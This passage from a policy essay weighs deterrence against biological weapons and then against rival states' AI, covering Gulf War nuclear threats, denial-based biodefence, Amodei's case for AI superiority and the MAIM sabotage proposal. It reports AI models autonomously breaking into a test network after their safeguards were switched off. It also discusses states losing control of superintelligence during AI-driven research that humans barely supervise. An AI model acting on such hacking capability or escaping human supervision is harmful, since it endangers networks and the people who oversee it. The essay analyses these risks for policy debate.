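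It isn't certain that Saddam understood the warning. According to Buch and Sagan, he claimed under interrogation after his capture that he hadn't known Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. But Baker said in 2010, in remarks reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War*, that Saddam had recalled the substance of the warning when his captors asked why he had held back.

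Saddam feared nuclear weapons, but he seems to have feared them regardless of what he did. Iddon reports in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* that, a month before invading Kuwait, Saddam told advisers the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him if the fighting got hard. David Palkki, who helped run the American archive of captured Iraqi records, told a 2010 forum summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* that Iraq prepared for a nuclear strike by rehearsing the evacuation of parts of Baghdad and dispersing the Republican Guard. Saddam had also believed since the late 1970s that Washington wanted to overthrow him, so he learned little from the threat of regime change.

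The inequality from the first section can be adjusted to allow for this. Suppose that the attacker sees a probability p₁ of punishment if it attacks and p₀ if it does not. Only the difference deters, and an attack pays when

(1 − d)G > (p₁ − p₀)C

Suppose an attacker would gain 100, the target has no defence, punishment would inflict a loss of 1,000, and the chance of punishment after an attack, p₁, is 0.5. If the attacker expects to be safe as long as it holds back, attacking adds 500 to its expected loss, far more than the gain, and the threat works. If it expects a 0.45 chance of punishment even when it holds back, attacking adds only 50, less than the gain, and the same threat fails. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if compliance averts the pain. To deter biological attack by threatening a regime, a government therefore has to convince the regime that it will survive if it refrains.

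Historians who have studied the records disagree about how much credit the United States deserves. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of explanations and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence "played only a minimal role". Palkki thinks deterrence did succeed, but through several causes together, and that the nuclear threat, the threat to the regime and technical problems with the weapons do not individually explain the outcome. Iraqi leaders concluded that their chemical and biological weapons had kept the Americans out of Baghdad. That inference is as weak as the American one, since the United Nations resolutions demanded only that Iraq leave Kuwait. The war is therefore poor evidence that nuclear weapons deter biological attack or that a weak state can protect itself with biological weapons.

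### The commitment trap

Sagan argues that threatening nuclear retaliation for a biological attack creates a "commitment trap." If an attack occurs anyway, a president who made the threat will feel bound to carry it out to protect his own reputation and the country's. That pressure makes the threat believable, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if deterrence fails.

An explicit threat to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons could make an attack less likely but nuclear use more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a biological attack in some crisis is 10 per cent, and that a president who had made no threat would respond to an attack with nuclear weapons 5 per cent of the time. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 per cent. If an explicit threat halved the chance of attack to 5 per cent but raised the chance of a nuclear response to 40 per cent, the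 chance of nuclear use would rise to 2 per cent, four times as high.

No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so Sagan's main evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, Kennedy gave vague public warnings against Soviet missiles in Cuba. When the missiles were found in October, he told advisers that he should have said he didn't care, but that he now had to act because of what he had said. The episode supports the claim that public warnings commit presidents to act. But Kennedy could still choose a less violent response, and he ordered a naval blockade instead of an air strike.

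Sagan adds that nuclear threats may lead a frightened enemy to loosen its controls, which raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. The Iraqi recordings give this some support. In January 1991, Saddam told his commanders that if they no longer heard his voice, they would hear someone else's and could then attack. Sagan would replace the nuclear threat with a firm promise of prompt and devastating conventional retaliation.

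In *Don't Rule It In and Don't Rule It Out*, Utgoff replied to an earlier version of this argument by imagining a regional aggressor able to attack a dozen large cities with chemical or biological weapons. Conventional bombing might not do as much damage, or do it quickly enough, because the aggressor would hide its leaders and remaining weapons. With thousands dying, public anger would make nuclear retaliation seem almost unavoidable, whatever the government had said beforehand. A pledge never to use nuclear weapons could therefore mislead an enemy into an attack that provoked nuclear retaliation.

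Utgoff also opposes a fixed promise of nuclear retaliation because it would suggest to other countries that they too need nuclear weapons against biological threats. The promise would also commit the United States to keeping nuclear weapons indefinitely, since it may never be possible to verify that every state has given up biological ones.

Utgoff and Sagan differ most over what would drive a president's decision. If grief and anger would decide it, as Utgoff expects, an earlier threat adds little danger and vagueness is simply honest. That seems plausible after an attack that killed hundreds of thousands. After a small or doubtful attack there would be less anger, so the earlier threat would influence the decision more, and Sagan's worry carries more weight.

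### What the nuclear powers now declare

In 1995 the United States repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless they attacked in association with a nuclear power. But its officials kept hinting that the promise might not hold after a chemical or biological attack, a policy known as calculated ambiguity. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's formal statement of nuclear policy, described nuclear forces as partly a hedge against chemical, biological, cyber and large conventional threats. Joe Biden wrote in 2020 that the sole purpose of nuclear forces should be to deter or answer nuclear attack, but his administration's 2022 review kept a role for them against "other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". *Beyond nuclear deterrence* (Ward and Siegmann, 2023) criticises that phrase as too vague to show which attacks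 might draw a nuclear response.

That is still the latest formal review. In 2026 the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of another, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official leading it, said in August that he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" for the president. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that the new guidance will give more weight to tactical nuclear weapons, for regional crises in which American survival is not at stake. On 24 November two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defense secretary to drop the plans. They fear that leaders will find smaller weapons more "usable", Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical"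 Nuclear Weapons*.

Officials have discussed the new options mainly for regional war against nuclear-armed rivals, but the shift could also affect biological deterrence. An enemy may find the threat of a small nuclear response more credible than the threat of a large one. The Joint Chiefs defended the biological arsenal on similar grounds in 1969, and the same objection applies, that the enemy may then expect to keep the exchange small.

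According to *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024), Britain, France and Russia also reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks. In its 2021 defence and foreign policy review, Britain promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but said it could reconsider if chemical and biological capabilities, or new technologies with a comparable impact, made that necessary. Russia has long said it could use nuclear weapons if it or its allies were attacked with any weapon of mass destruction. France says it would defend its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined.

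### Rivals that have nuclear weapons too

The American and British promises cover the states against which a nuclear threat is most credible. A country without nuclear weapons could not reply in kind to a nuclear strike, whereas Russia or China could destroy American cities. Sagan lists the damage from such a counterattack among the factors an adversary weighs when judging whether a threat is credible. In the illustration, if an attacker is 90 per cent sure of being identified and puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at 20 per cent, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 180, more than its gain of 100. If the attacker's own missiles reduce the chance of retaliation to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 18.

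The threat of nuclear retaliation can still deter a nuclear power. A biological attack that killed a large part of the American population would be close to a nuclear attack in its effects, and few leaders would count on the United States to hold back. Retaliation is most doubtful after a limited attack, when the victim has more to lose by escalating than it has already lost.

### Separating nuclear weapons from biological threats

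Some analysts would take biological attack out of nuclear policy altogether. Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber, both former Pentagon officials, argued for this in Defense News after the first two years of COVID-19. American intelligence agencies still could not say with high certainty whether the pandemic had begun naturally or in a laboratory, and China, Iran and Russia had accused the United States of making the virus. Similar confusion during a war could lead a government to threaten nuclear retaliation for a natural outbreak. Parthemore and Weber also doubt that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters, since several chemical attacks and many serious cyberattacks took place while it was in force.

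Siegmann adds that a victim may struggle to identify who carried out a biological attack, and that Western governments weaken the taboo against nuclear use when they threaten nuclear retaliation for attacks with other weapons. Such threats would be awkward for countries that condemn Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

Supporters of ambiguity can reply that the chemical attacks of those years were small and struck other countries, so they show only that nuclear weapons don't deter minor attacks on third parties, which nobody expected them to do. Those attacks don't show whether nuclear weapons deter a catastrophic attack on the United States, and neither does the absence of one. Critics of nuclear threats often answer that the arsenal's existence alone would deter a catastrophic attack, without any declaration. Sagan finds this inconsistent. If an attacker doesn't believe a hint of nuclear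 retaliation, it is hard to see why silence would worry it more.

The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because Parthemore and Weber would keep the threat of conventional punishment, and no declaration can prevent a president from changing policy after a disaster. A narrower nuclear policy would mainly reduce the chance of a nuclear response to a small or ambiguous event, where the nuclear threat was already least believable.

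### How denial reduces the gain

The technology used against COVID-19 has made denial much more practical, as Parthemore and Weber (2021) argue in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. Denial combines several kinds of defence.

Early detection limits spread. If infections double every three days, health authorities that act nine days sooner face an eighth as many cases. Genetic sequencing of samples can then identify the organism and guide the design of tests, drugs and vaccines. Existing vaccines protect people in advance, and methods such as mRNA shorten the wait for new ones. Masks and filtered air protect people during that wait and can work before anyone has identified the organism. Without stockpiles and spare factory capacity, an attacker could count on hospitals and armies running out of supplies.

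Defence of this kind also makes the other threats more effective. In the 1969 illustration, an attacker stood to gain 100 from a limited biological attack and discounted nuclear retaliation so heavily that its expected loss was only 45, so it attacked. If defences give the attack a 60 per cent chance of failing, the expected gain drops to 40, below the expected loss, and the same threat is enough to deter the attacker. The Joint Chiefs wanted a biological arsenal to close that gap, but better protection closes it without one. Protection also helps if deterrence fails or the outbreak turns out to be natural.

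Utgoff reached a similar view from the other side of the nuclear debate. He argued that good defences would limit the damage from an attack enough for conventional bombing to be a sufficient reply. He put the extra cost of protecting troops at $2,000 to $3,000 per person in the late 1990s, or $2–3 billion for a force of a million. Protecting civilians should cost less per person, because most can stay indoors with clean air and don't need protective suits or masks built for combat. He thought the harder problems were organisation and political support.

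### The warning against relying on denial

*A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, published in March 2026 by the National Defense University's Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, warns that relying on denial alone is risky. The study grew out of two roundtables the university held with specialists from across the government in the winter and spring of 2025.

*Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) sets out the case against relying on denial alone. Defences react to an attack that has already begun. No detection system is guaranteed to catch a new organism early, and soldiers and civilians fall ill while countermeasures are developed and distributed. Biotechnology is also spreading to small states and private groups, which multiplies the possible attacks. Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* similarly argues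 that nuclear weapons come in two main types but engineered organisms could take countless forms, so an attacker can look for one that existing defences miss.

DiEuliis and Giordano therefore propose two further approaches. Disruption means interfering with a weapons programme, for example by seizing equipment, imposing sanctions or attacking its computers. Diminishment means shrinking a rival's capacity over time by restricting its access to materials, laboratory equipment and expertise. They also want clear policies for a proportionate response. They admit that such pressure could drive programmes further into hiding and hold back useful research, which is a serious problem when the same laboratories make medicines.

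The government has taken up this mixture of methods. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (Tune, 2026) reports that Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence policy, said at the study's launch that users of biological weapons "will regret their choice", but did not say how. Discussion there centred on four elements of deterrence: capability, credibility, communication and commitment. Communication is difficult. Washington chose its words very carefully in 1991, but it remains unclear what Saddam understood. The Pentagon is also preparing an update to its Biodefense Posture Review.

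The best case for denial allows for most of this criticism. Leading advocates such as Parthemore and Weber never proposed denial alone. Defences can deter without stopping every attack, because an attacker deciding whether to break a near-universal ban needs some confidence of success. Broad defences also answer much of the objection about variety. Filtered air and a good mask work against organisms nobody has seen before, and sequencing can detect an unfamiliar organism without a test designed for it. The objection about time is stronger, because a new vaccine can protect a country over months but will not keep an airbase running next week. The value of denial therefore depends a good deal on what the attacker wants.

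### What governments allege

In its 2021 report on arms control compliance, the State Department determined that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It also raised concerns that China and Iran were doing work that the BWC does not allow. By November 2024, according to Siegmann, the United States was publicly saying that Russia, Iran and North Korea were all pursuing offensive programmes.

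Russia has accused the United States in turn. In 2022 its foreign ministry said the Pentagon was funding military-biological laboratories in Ukraine, and its defence ministry claimed the laboratories planned to spread disease through migratory birds, bats and other animals. The State Department called the claims absurd, noting that nobody could steer the birds away from Russia's neighbours. Siegmann says independent investigators have debunked the Russian charges.

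The American government has been more careful in its claims about China. Mauroni and Cross (2025), in *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, report that it believes China ran an offensive programme from the 1960s until at least the late 1980s. It has repeatedly expressed concern about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. When they wrote, it had not claimed that China has an offensive programme now, and China has never admitted to having one.

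Mauroni and Cross suspect more than the government alleges. They point to the close ties between China's civilian biotechnology and its army, and to Chinese officers who wrote between 2005 and 2020 about weapons aimed at particular genes or at the brain. They also quote the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, on biology as a new field of conflict. These writings show interest but are weak evidence of a programme. The textbook lists new biological weapons alongside epidemics, bioterrorism and natural disasters, so it may be describing threats China wants to guard against. Mauroni and Cross worry that the lack of open discussion since 2020 means the work has become secret, but it could also reflect a loss of interest or a wish to avoid suspicion after COVID-19.

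### Would deterrence fail against China?

Mauroni and Cross argue that neither standard form of deterrence would stop China from using biological weapons on a limited scale during an invasion of Taiwan. In their view, a threat of nuclear retaliation would not be credible unless the attack caused many American casualties. They also argue that China's leaders would have little fear of further conventional strikes if they were already fighting for one of their central national goals, and that China's nuclear arsenal and regional strength would restrain American leaders. Mauroni and Cross cite Russia's battlefield use of banned but non-lethal chemicals in Ukraine as a parallel.

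This problem weakened the threat to Saddam. Once a major war has begun, the attacker is already suffering much of the threatened harm, so p₁ and p₀ are close together. Their argument is convincing for small attacks during such a war, but much less so for an attack on American cities or one in peacetime. A biological arsenal would not solve the problem either, because a biological counterattack would take weeks to have any effect and would add little to the losses of a government that had already accepted a war with the United States.

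They say denial will fail because America's partners in the region are unprepared and because Washington has cut its health security work and underfunded its military biodefence, but governments could change both. Mauroni and Cross themselves recommend protecting military infrastructure in the Pacific against new biological threats, including those that damage equipment. This is denial applied to the targets China would have most reason to attack. Keeping ports and airbases working through the first weeks of a war is a much smaller task than protecting a whole population, though it could deter China only if China knew the bases could keep working.

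## The case for matching a rival's AI

The United States could give up biological weapons because it had other ways to deter a biological attack or limit the damage. People who want to match a rival's AI argue that AI has no such substitute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes this case in the most detail in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

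### Amodei's argument

The argument concerns what Amodei calls powerful AI. Such a system would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on its own for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be only a year or two away, though it may take longer. His reasoning about rival states has six steps:

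1. If one state's military controlled such a system and other states had nothing similar, they could hardly defend themselves. It would be like a war between humans and mice.
2. Countermeasures to AI-run drones, cyberattacks and propaganda may exist, but only a state with comparably powerful AI could make them work.
3. Security therefore depends on the balance of power in AI.
4. That balance may not last, because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead.
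5. Autocracies would keep going if democracies stopped, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.
6. Democracies must therefore "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and must not let one reach self-improving AI first.

Most of this argument depends on the claim that only AI can defend against AI. Amodei considers alternatives, such as fighting drones with drones or improving computer security, but argues that a state with weaker AI would lose those contests too. He thinks attack and defence in cyberspace may be fairly evenly balanced, but that this would not help a state whose opponent had the world's most powerful AI. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would make up for having weaker AI.

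He does not want democracies to copy everything an autocracy might do with AI, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate defensive uses, but fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore suggests oversight from outside the executive branch and an international taboo on the worst uses of AI.

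The proposal goes beyond deterrence in one respect. Amodei writes that a democratic coalition with the strongest AI could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. That is closer to compellence, because it would make rivals change how they govern. He would also deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he thinks could delay the country by a few years at most. Democracies could use some of that time to develop AI more carefully.

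### Palantir and the end of the atomic age

In April 2026 Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armies and spy agencies, claimed that nuclear deterrence is giving way to deterrence based on AI. The claim is one of 22 points in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a summary Palantir posted on the social network X of a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska. Palantir also says that software will be the basis of hard power in this century, and that America's adversaries will build AI weapons without stopping to debate them.

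Amodei gives reasons that others can examine, but the 22 points do not explain what an AI deterrent would threaten to do, or why nuclear weapons would stop deterring. Governments still seem to believe that nuclear weapons deter, since the Pentagon is planning new nuclear options.

Both companies stand to gain if governments accept these arguments. Palantir took on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 because of employee protests, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. DW's *Palantir* (2026) lists the US Army, the CIA and European security agencies among its customers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth $800 million to four companies, including Anthropic, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence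 think tank RUSI. The export controls that Amodei favours would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Amodei's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and his position is more than a sales pitch. He lists AI companies among the actors that might abuse AI to seize power, and when RUSI published its commentary, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a complicated separation. His commercial interest matters most for claims outsiders can't easily check, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how much today's models speed up work on the next ones.

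### Why an AI lead might keep growing

The case for matching a rival's AI differs from the old case for nuclear parity because nuclear destructive power has diminishing returns. In the inequality from the first section, once the cost of retaliation, C, is high enough, raising it further adds little, so a state with a thousand surviving warheads gains little by matching a rival's two thousand. A state with much better AI could change the other quantities instead. It might block more of its rival's attacks, which raises d, or disable the forces and communications that the rival needs for retaliation, which lowers r. A state with the second-best AI might therefore have a lot to fear from the state with the best.

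How much the follower has to fear depends on whether the lead grows. It may not grow even if AI helps to build better AI, because the follower's AI helps the follower too. The table gives two invented cases in which the leader starts 20 per cent ahead. In one, both sides double their capability every year. In the other, the rate of improvement rises with capability, so a system with a capability of 100 improves by 50 per cent in a year and a system with a capability of 200 improves by 100 per cent.

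| Year | Both double: follower, leader | Leader's multiple | Growth speeds up: follower, leader | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 120 | 1.2 | 100, 120 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 200, 240 | 1.2 | 150, 192 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 400, 480 | 1.2 | 263, 376 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 800, 960 | 1.2 | 607, 1,084 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1,600, 1,920 | 1.2 | 2,450, 6,964 | 2.8 |

If both sides' capabilities double every year, the follower stays about three months behind. It may be able to tolerate this if three months is too short for the leader to exploit. If growth accelerates, a small lead becomes a large one within four years, and a state that waits to see whether this is happening may find out too late. Amodei's fear of a runaway leader depends on something like accelerating growth.

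Several things could keep the lead small. Better AI still needs chips to run on and experiments to learn from, and Amodei himself acknowledges that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond. A follower can also steal the leader's models. The military power a state gains from AI may level off if factories limit how many drones it can build, or if defenders fix most of the flaws in their software. Nobody knows where these limits are, so the possibility of a compounding lead is a serious argument for staying close to the front, but a weaker one for having to be in front.

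### Matching and outclassing are different aims

Amodei's phrase "match and outclass" joins two aims that rest on different parts of the argument. A state needs to match its rival if defence requires comparable AI, but it needs to lead if the leader may gain an advantage that the other cannot overcome. Two rivals can have equally good AI, just as both can have enough nuclear weapons to deter each other, but only one can be ahead.

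If each side wants only to match the other, both can be satisfied at any level of capability. If each wants 120 per cent of what the other has, they can never both be satisfied, because when one side has 100, the other wants 120, and the first then wants 144.

Official American policy is to lead in military AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set the goal of "Military AI Dominance" in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy and described the change in warfare as a race. China's aim is less clear-cut. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the most ambitious goal of China's armed forces, the PLA, is "matching or exceeding" American military capabilities by mid-century. They see integrating AI as central to that effort.

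A state that only wants to match a rival's AI must still know how capable that AI is. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found it hard to tell how far either military had progressed in developing and adopting AI. Officials in 1969 had the same trouble with Soviet biological weapons. If a rival could be up to 30 per cent stronger than a government estimates, the government must aim for 130 per cent of its estimate to be sure of parity. The rival will probably see the extra 30 per cent as an attempt to get ahead.

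### What retaliation with AI would consist of

The meaning of retaliation in kind is obvious for nuclear weapons but less so for AI, because AI mostly improves other weapons. For AI, the meaning also depends on whether it is used in autonomous weapons, cyberattacks or targeting.

**Autonomous weapons.** CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by the human role in targeting, not by their hardware. A state could punish an attacker with a swarm of them, but missiles and aircraft can already do that. Cheap drones seem more useful for denial. Amodei thinks drones have been key to defending Ukraine and expects them to matter in defending Taiwan, though most of the drones used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

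The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new four-star headquarters, meant to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building affordable unmanned systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means making losses more expensive for the enemy than for the United States. This plan for winning battles could deter an enemy that expected to lose them, but it is not a threat of retaliation in kind.

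A defender may not need a swarm of its own either. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a Washington workshop where experts considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and weapons that disable electronics with microwaves or lasers. They thought the response should depend on the target, damage and casualties, and that the attacker's use of AI mattered little in itself.

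This counts against the claim that only AI can counter AI, at least for drones like today's. It isn't decisive, because workshop findings are opinions and Amodei is worried about drones designed by much more capable AI. Jamming also works only on drones that communicate with one another or with an operator. But low-cost interceptors, nets and guns can bring down small autonomous drones too, and a state can buy these defenses without leading in AI.

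The evidence for keeping up is stronger for cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April the institute had reported that an AI model had, for the first time, completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models could break into the much harder network without human help.

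*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing. It succeeded on all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168 of computing. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished but took almost three times as long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen on its earlier test networks.

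The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less complete improvement in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

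Still, the change from no successes to complete success within a few model generations supports Amodei's view that a gap in AI can matter a great deal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will "almost certainly be critical" to cyber resilience over the coming decade. Defenders can use the same kind of AI to harden systems, detect intruders and automate their response, as the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes. The institute's test of the Astra models did not measure how well this works, because nobody was defending the network. A government needs comparable AI to get these benefits, but it can buy access to a leading model from a domestic or allied company, and does not necessarily need its own AI industry or an arsenal of cyberweapons.

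Retaliation is harder than defence. A state could use AI to break into an attacker's networks, but it can't display that ability as it would a missile, because a rival that learns which flaw the attack would use can fix it. Kunertova notes that cyberattacks on military AI need good intelligence beforehand and that their effects are hard to assess at the time. Amodei also considers cyberattacks much less likely than biological ones to kill people. The damage from retaliation may therefore be smaller and less certain than that from a nuclear strike, which could make an attacker more willing to take the risk.

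The main example of AI-assisted targeting is the 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that RUSI considers impossible for humans alone. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly with Anthropic's Claude running inside it. Maven brings data from many sources onto one screen and helps staff identify and track targets, compare plans, assign weapons, estimate civilian harm and assess the damage afterwards. It is unclear how closely humans oversaw the targeting in Iran, but Maven does not simply turn raw data into approved targets.

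In this case the punishment is ordinary bombs and missiles, which AI lets a military deliver faster. That could strengthen conventional deterrence, since an attacker might expect to lose much of its force within days. AI also spreads mistakes faster. An American strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians by RUSI's count, apparently because of faulty old data. RUSI's analysts blame the people who failed to check the data, but also warn that the pace of machines may start to drive human decisions. A country threatened with this kind of campaign would gain more from dispersing its forces and strengthening its air defences than from buying its own targeting software, which would not stop incoming bombs.

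Matching a rival's AI therefore does little to create a new kind of retaliation. Its main benefits are better defences, especially for computer networks, and more effective conventional forces.

### The argument works equally well in Beijing

Apart from its preference for democracies, Amodei's reasoning would apply to any state that could build powerful AI. A Chinese strategist could accept every step but the last and conclude instead that China must match and outclass the United States. Chinese military writers already make similar claims. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that treated the Iran war as proof of AI's strategic value. The article called the rapid conversion of AI for combat "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to gain the advantage in future wars. Before the war, *PLA Watch #1* (Morris and Gao,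 2025) had covered PLA views on deterrence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, attacks the distinction between democracies and autocracies that is supposed to break this symmetry. It argues that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive abroad. By that standard, the magazine considers the United States the greater threat. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma and advises readers to discount his predictions because his company profits from them.

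The comparison is one-sided because it presents China as the far more trustworthy power without discussing Taiwan, which Amodei describes as under cyberattack. But the logical point doesn't depend on the comparison. China's leaders won't accept American predominance just because an American thinks democracies are safer, any more than Washington would accept Chinese predominance.

The argument can be sound even though it applies equally to both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can reason correctly and both can still end up worse off. But the argument can't describe a stable outcome, because the side that falls behind has the same reason to catch up that the leader had for getting ahead.

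### Is the race inevitable?

Palantir takes for granted that someone will build AI weapons. Amodei argues that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the development of powerful AI is "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe is simple, other companies would soon replace any that stopped, and no mechanism exists to enforce a halt between states.

Amodei's support for export controls somewhat weakens this claim. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and believes the controls could hold China back for a few years. If so, the technology can be slowed, and the same bottleneck might help governments enforce a limit on both sides. Amodei could reply that blocking a rival's purchases is easier than getting every government to restrain itself, and that China will eventually make its own chips. Both points are reasonable, but they show that restraint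 would be difficult and perhaps temporary, not that it is impossible.

The claim that adversaries "will proceed" is not enough to justify matching their weapons. The Soviet Union proceeded with biological weapons after the United States renounced them in 1969, but the United States did not have to follow because it had other means of deterrence. The case for matching a rival's AI therefore also depends on the claim that other means of deterrence will fail.

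### How quickly better AI becomes military power

Armed forces often take years to make use of a general-purpose technology such as AI. They need usable data, trained people, new procedures and equipment that works together, so a lead of a few months in AI models may be worth little on the battlefield. Project Maven had been running for nearly a decade before the Iran war. The Autonomous Warfare Command needs authority from Congress and new career fields for robotics specialists. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the January memorandum requires the newest models to reach American forces within 30 days of public release, which suggests that the Pentagon also sees slow adoption as a problem.

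If adoption is the bottleneck, a country can stay safe for some time without the best models, as long as it uses the ones it has well. Racing for the lead may then be a waste. In one of Kunertova's scenarios for NATO, governments overestimate the near-term benefits of AI and compete for "phantom AI advantages", and this competition makes the world less stable without making anyone stronger.

Cyberattack is the main exception, because an attacker can use a better model without retraining an army. When the institute first tested OpenAI's models, they broke into its hardest network. A defender that took years to adopt new AI could be exposed to a rival that took weeks. The case for keeping up is therefore strongest for protecting computer networks, which a country can do without threatening anyone. It is weaker for drones and targeting systems, where a lead takes longer to build and a rival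 has more time to respond.

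## Deterring AI projects by the threat of sabotage

Amodei fears that a small lead in AI could become permanent, so he concludes that democracies must gain it first. States with the same fear may instead try to stop anyone from gaining such a lead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a deterrence regime of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat would discourage all of them from trying.

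A state can make this threat without matching its rival's AI, as long as it has spies, hackers or missiles that can reach the project before it succeeds. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia can't compete in AI. If MAIM works, even a state that is far behind can protect itself, contrary to Amodei's view.

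### The proposal

The argument starts from the fear that one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage by being the only one to control superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Rivals would be in danger even if the state that owned the system meant well, because it might lose control of it. Their motive to stop the project depends only on what they believe, whether or not superintelligence would bring dominance. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI.

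Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could accelerate progress enough to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Humans would also supervise this work least closely, so the risk of losing control would be high.

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert interference with a project, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for states to be willing to bomb data centres. But Yudkowsky wanted them to enforce an international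 moratorium, whereas under MAIM each state acts on its own judgement and needs no treaty.

Several measures are meant to keep the standoff stable. States would tell one another which kinds of project they would attack. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them. Over time they would add inspections and other ways to verify what each side was doing. MAIM is one part of a larger strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive. The strategy therefore assumes that AI development will continue, and MAIM is meant to rule out a sudden grab for monopoly.

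### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

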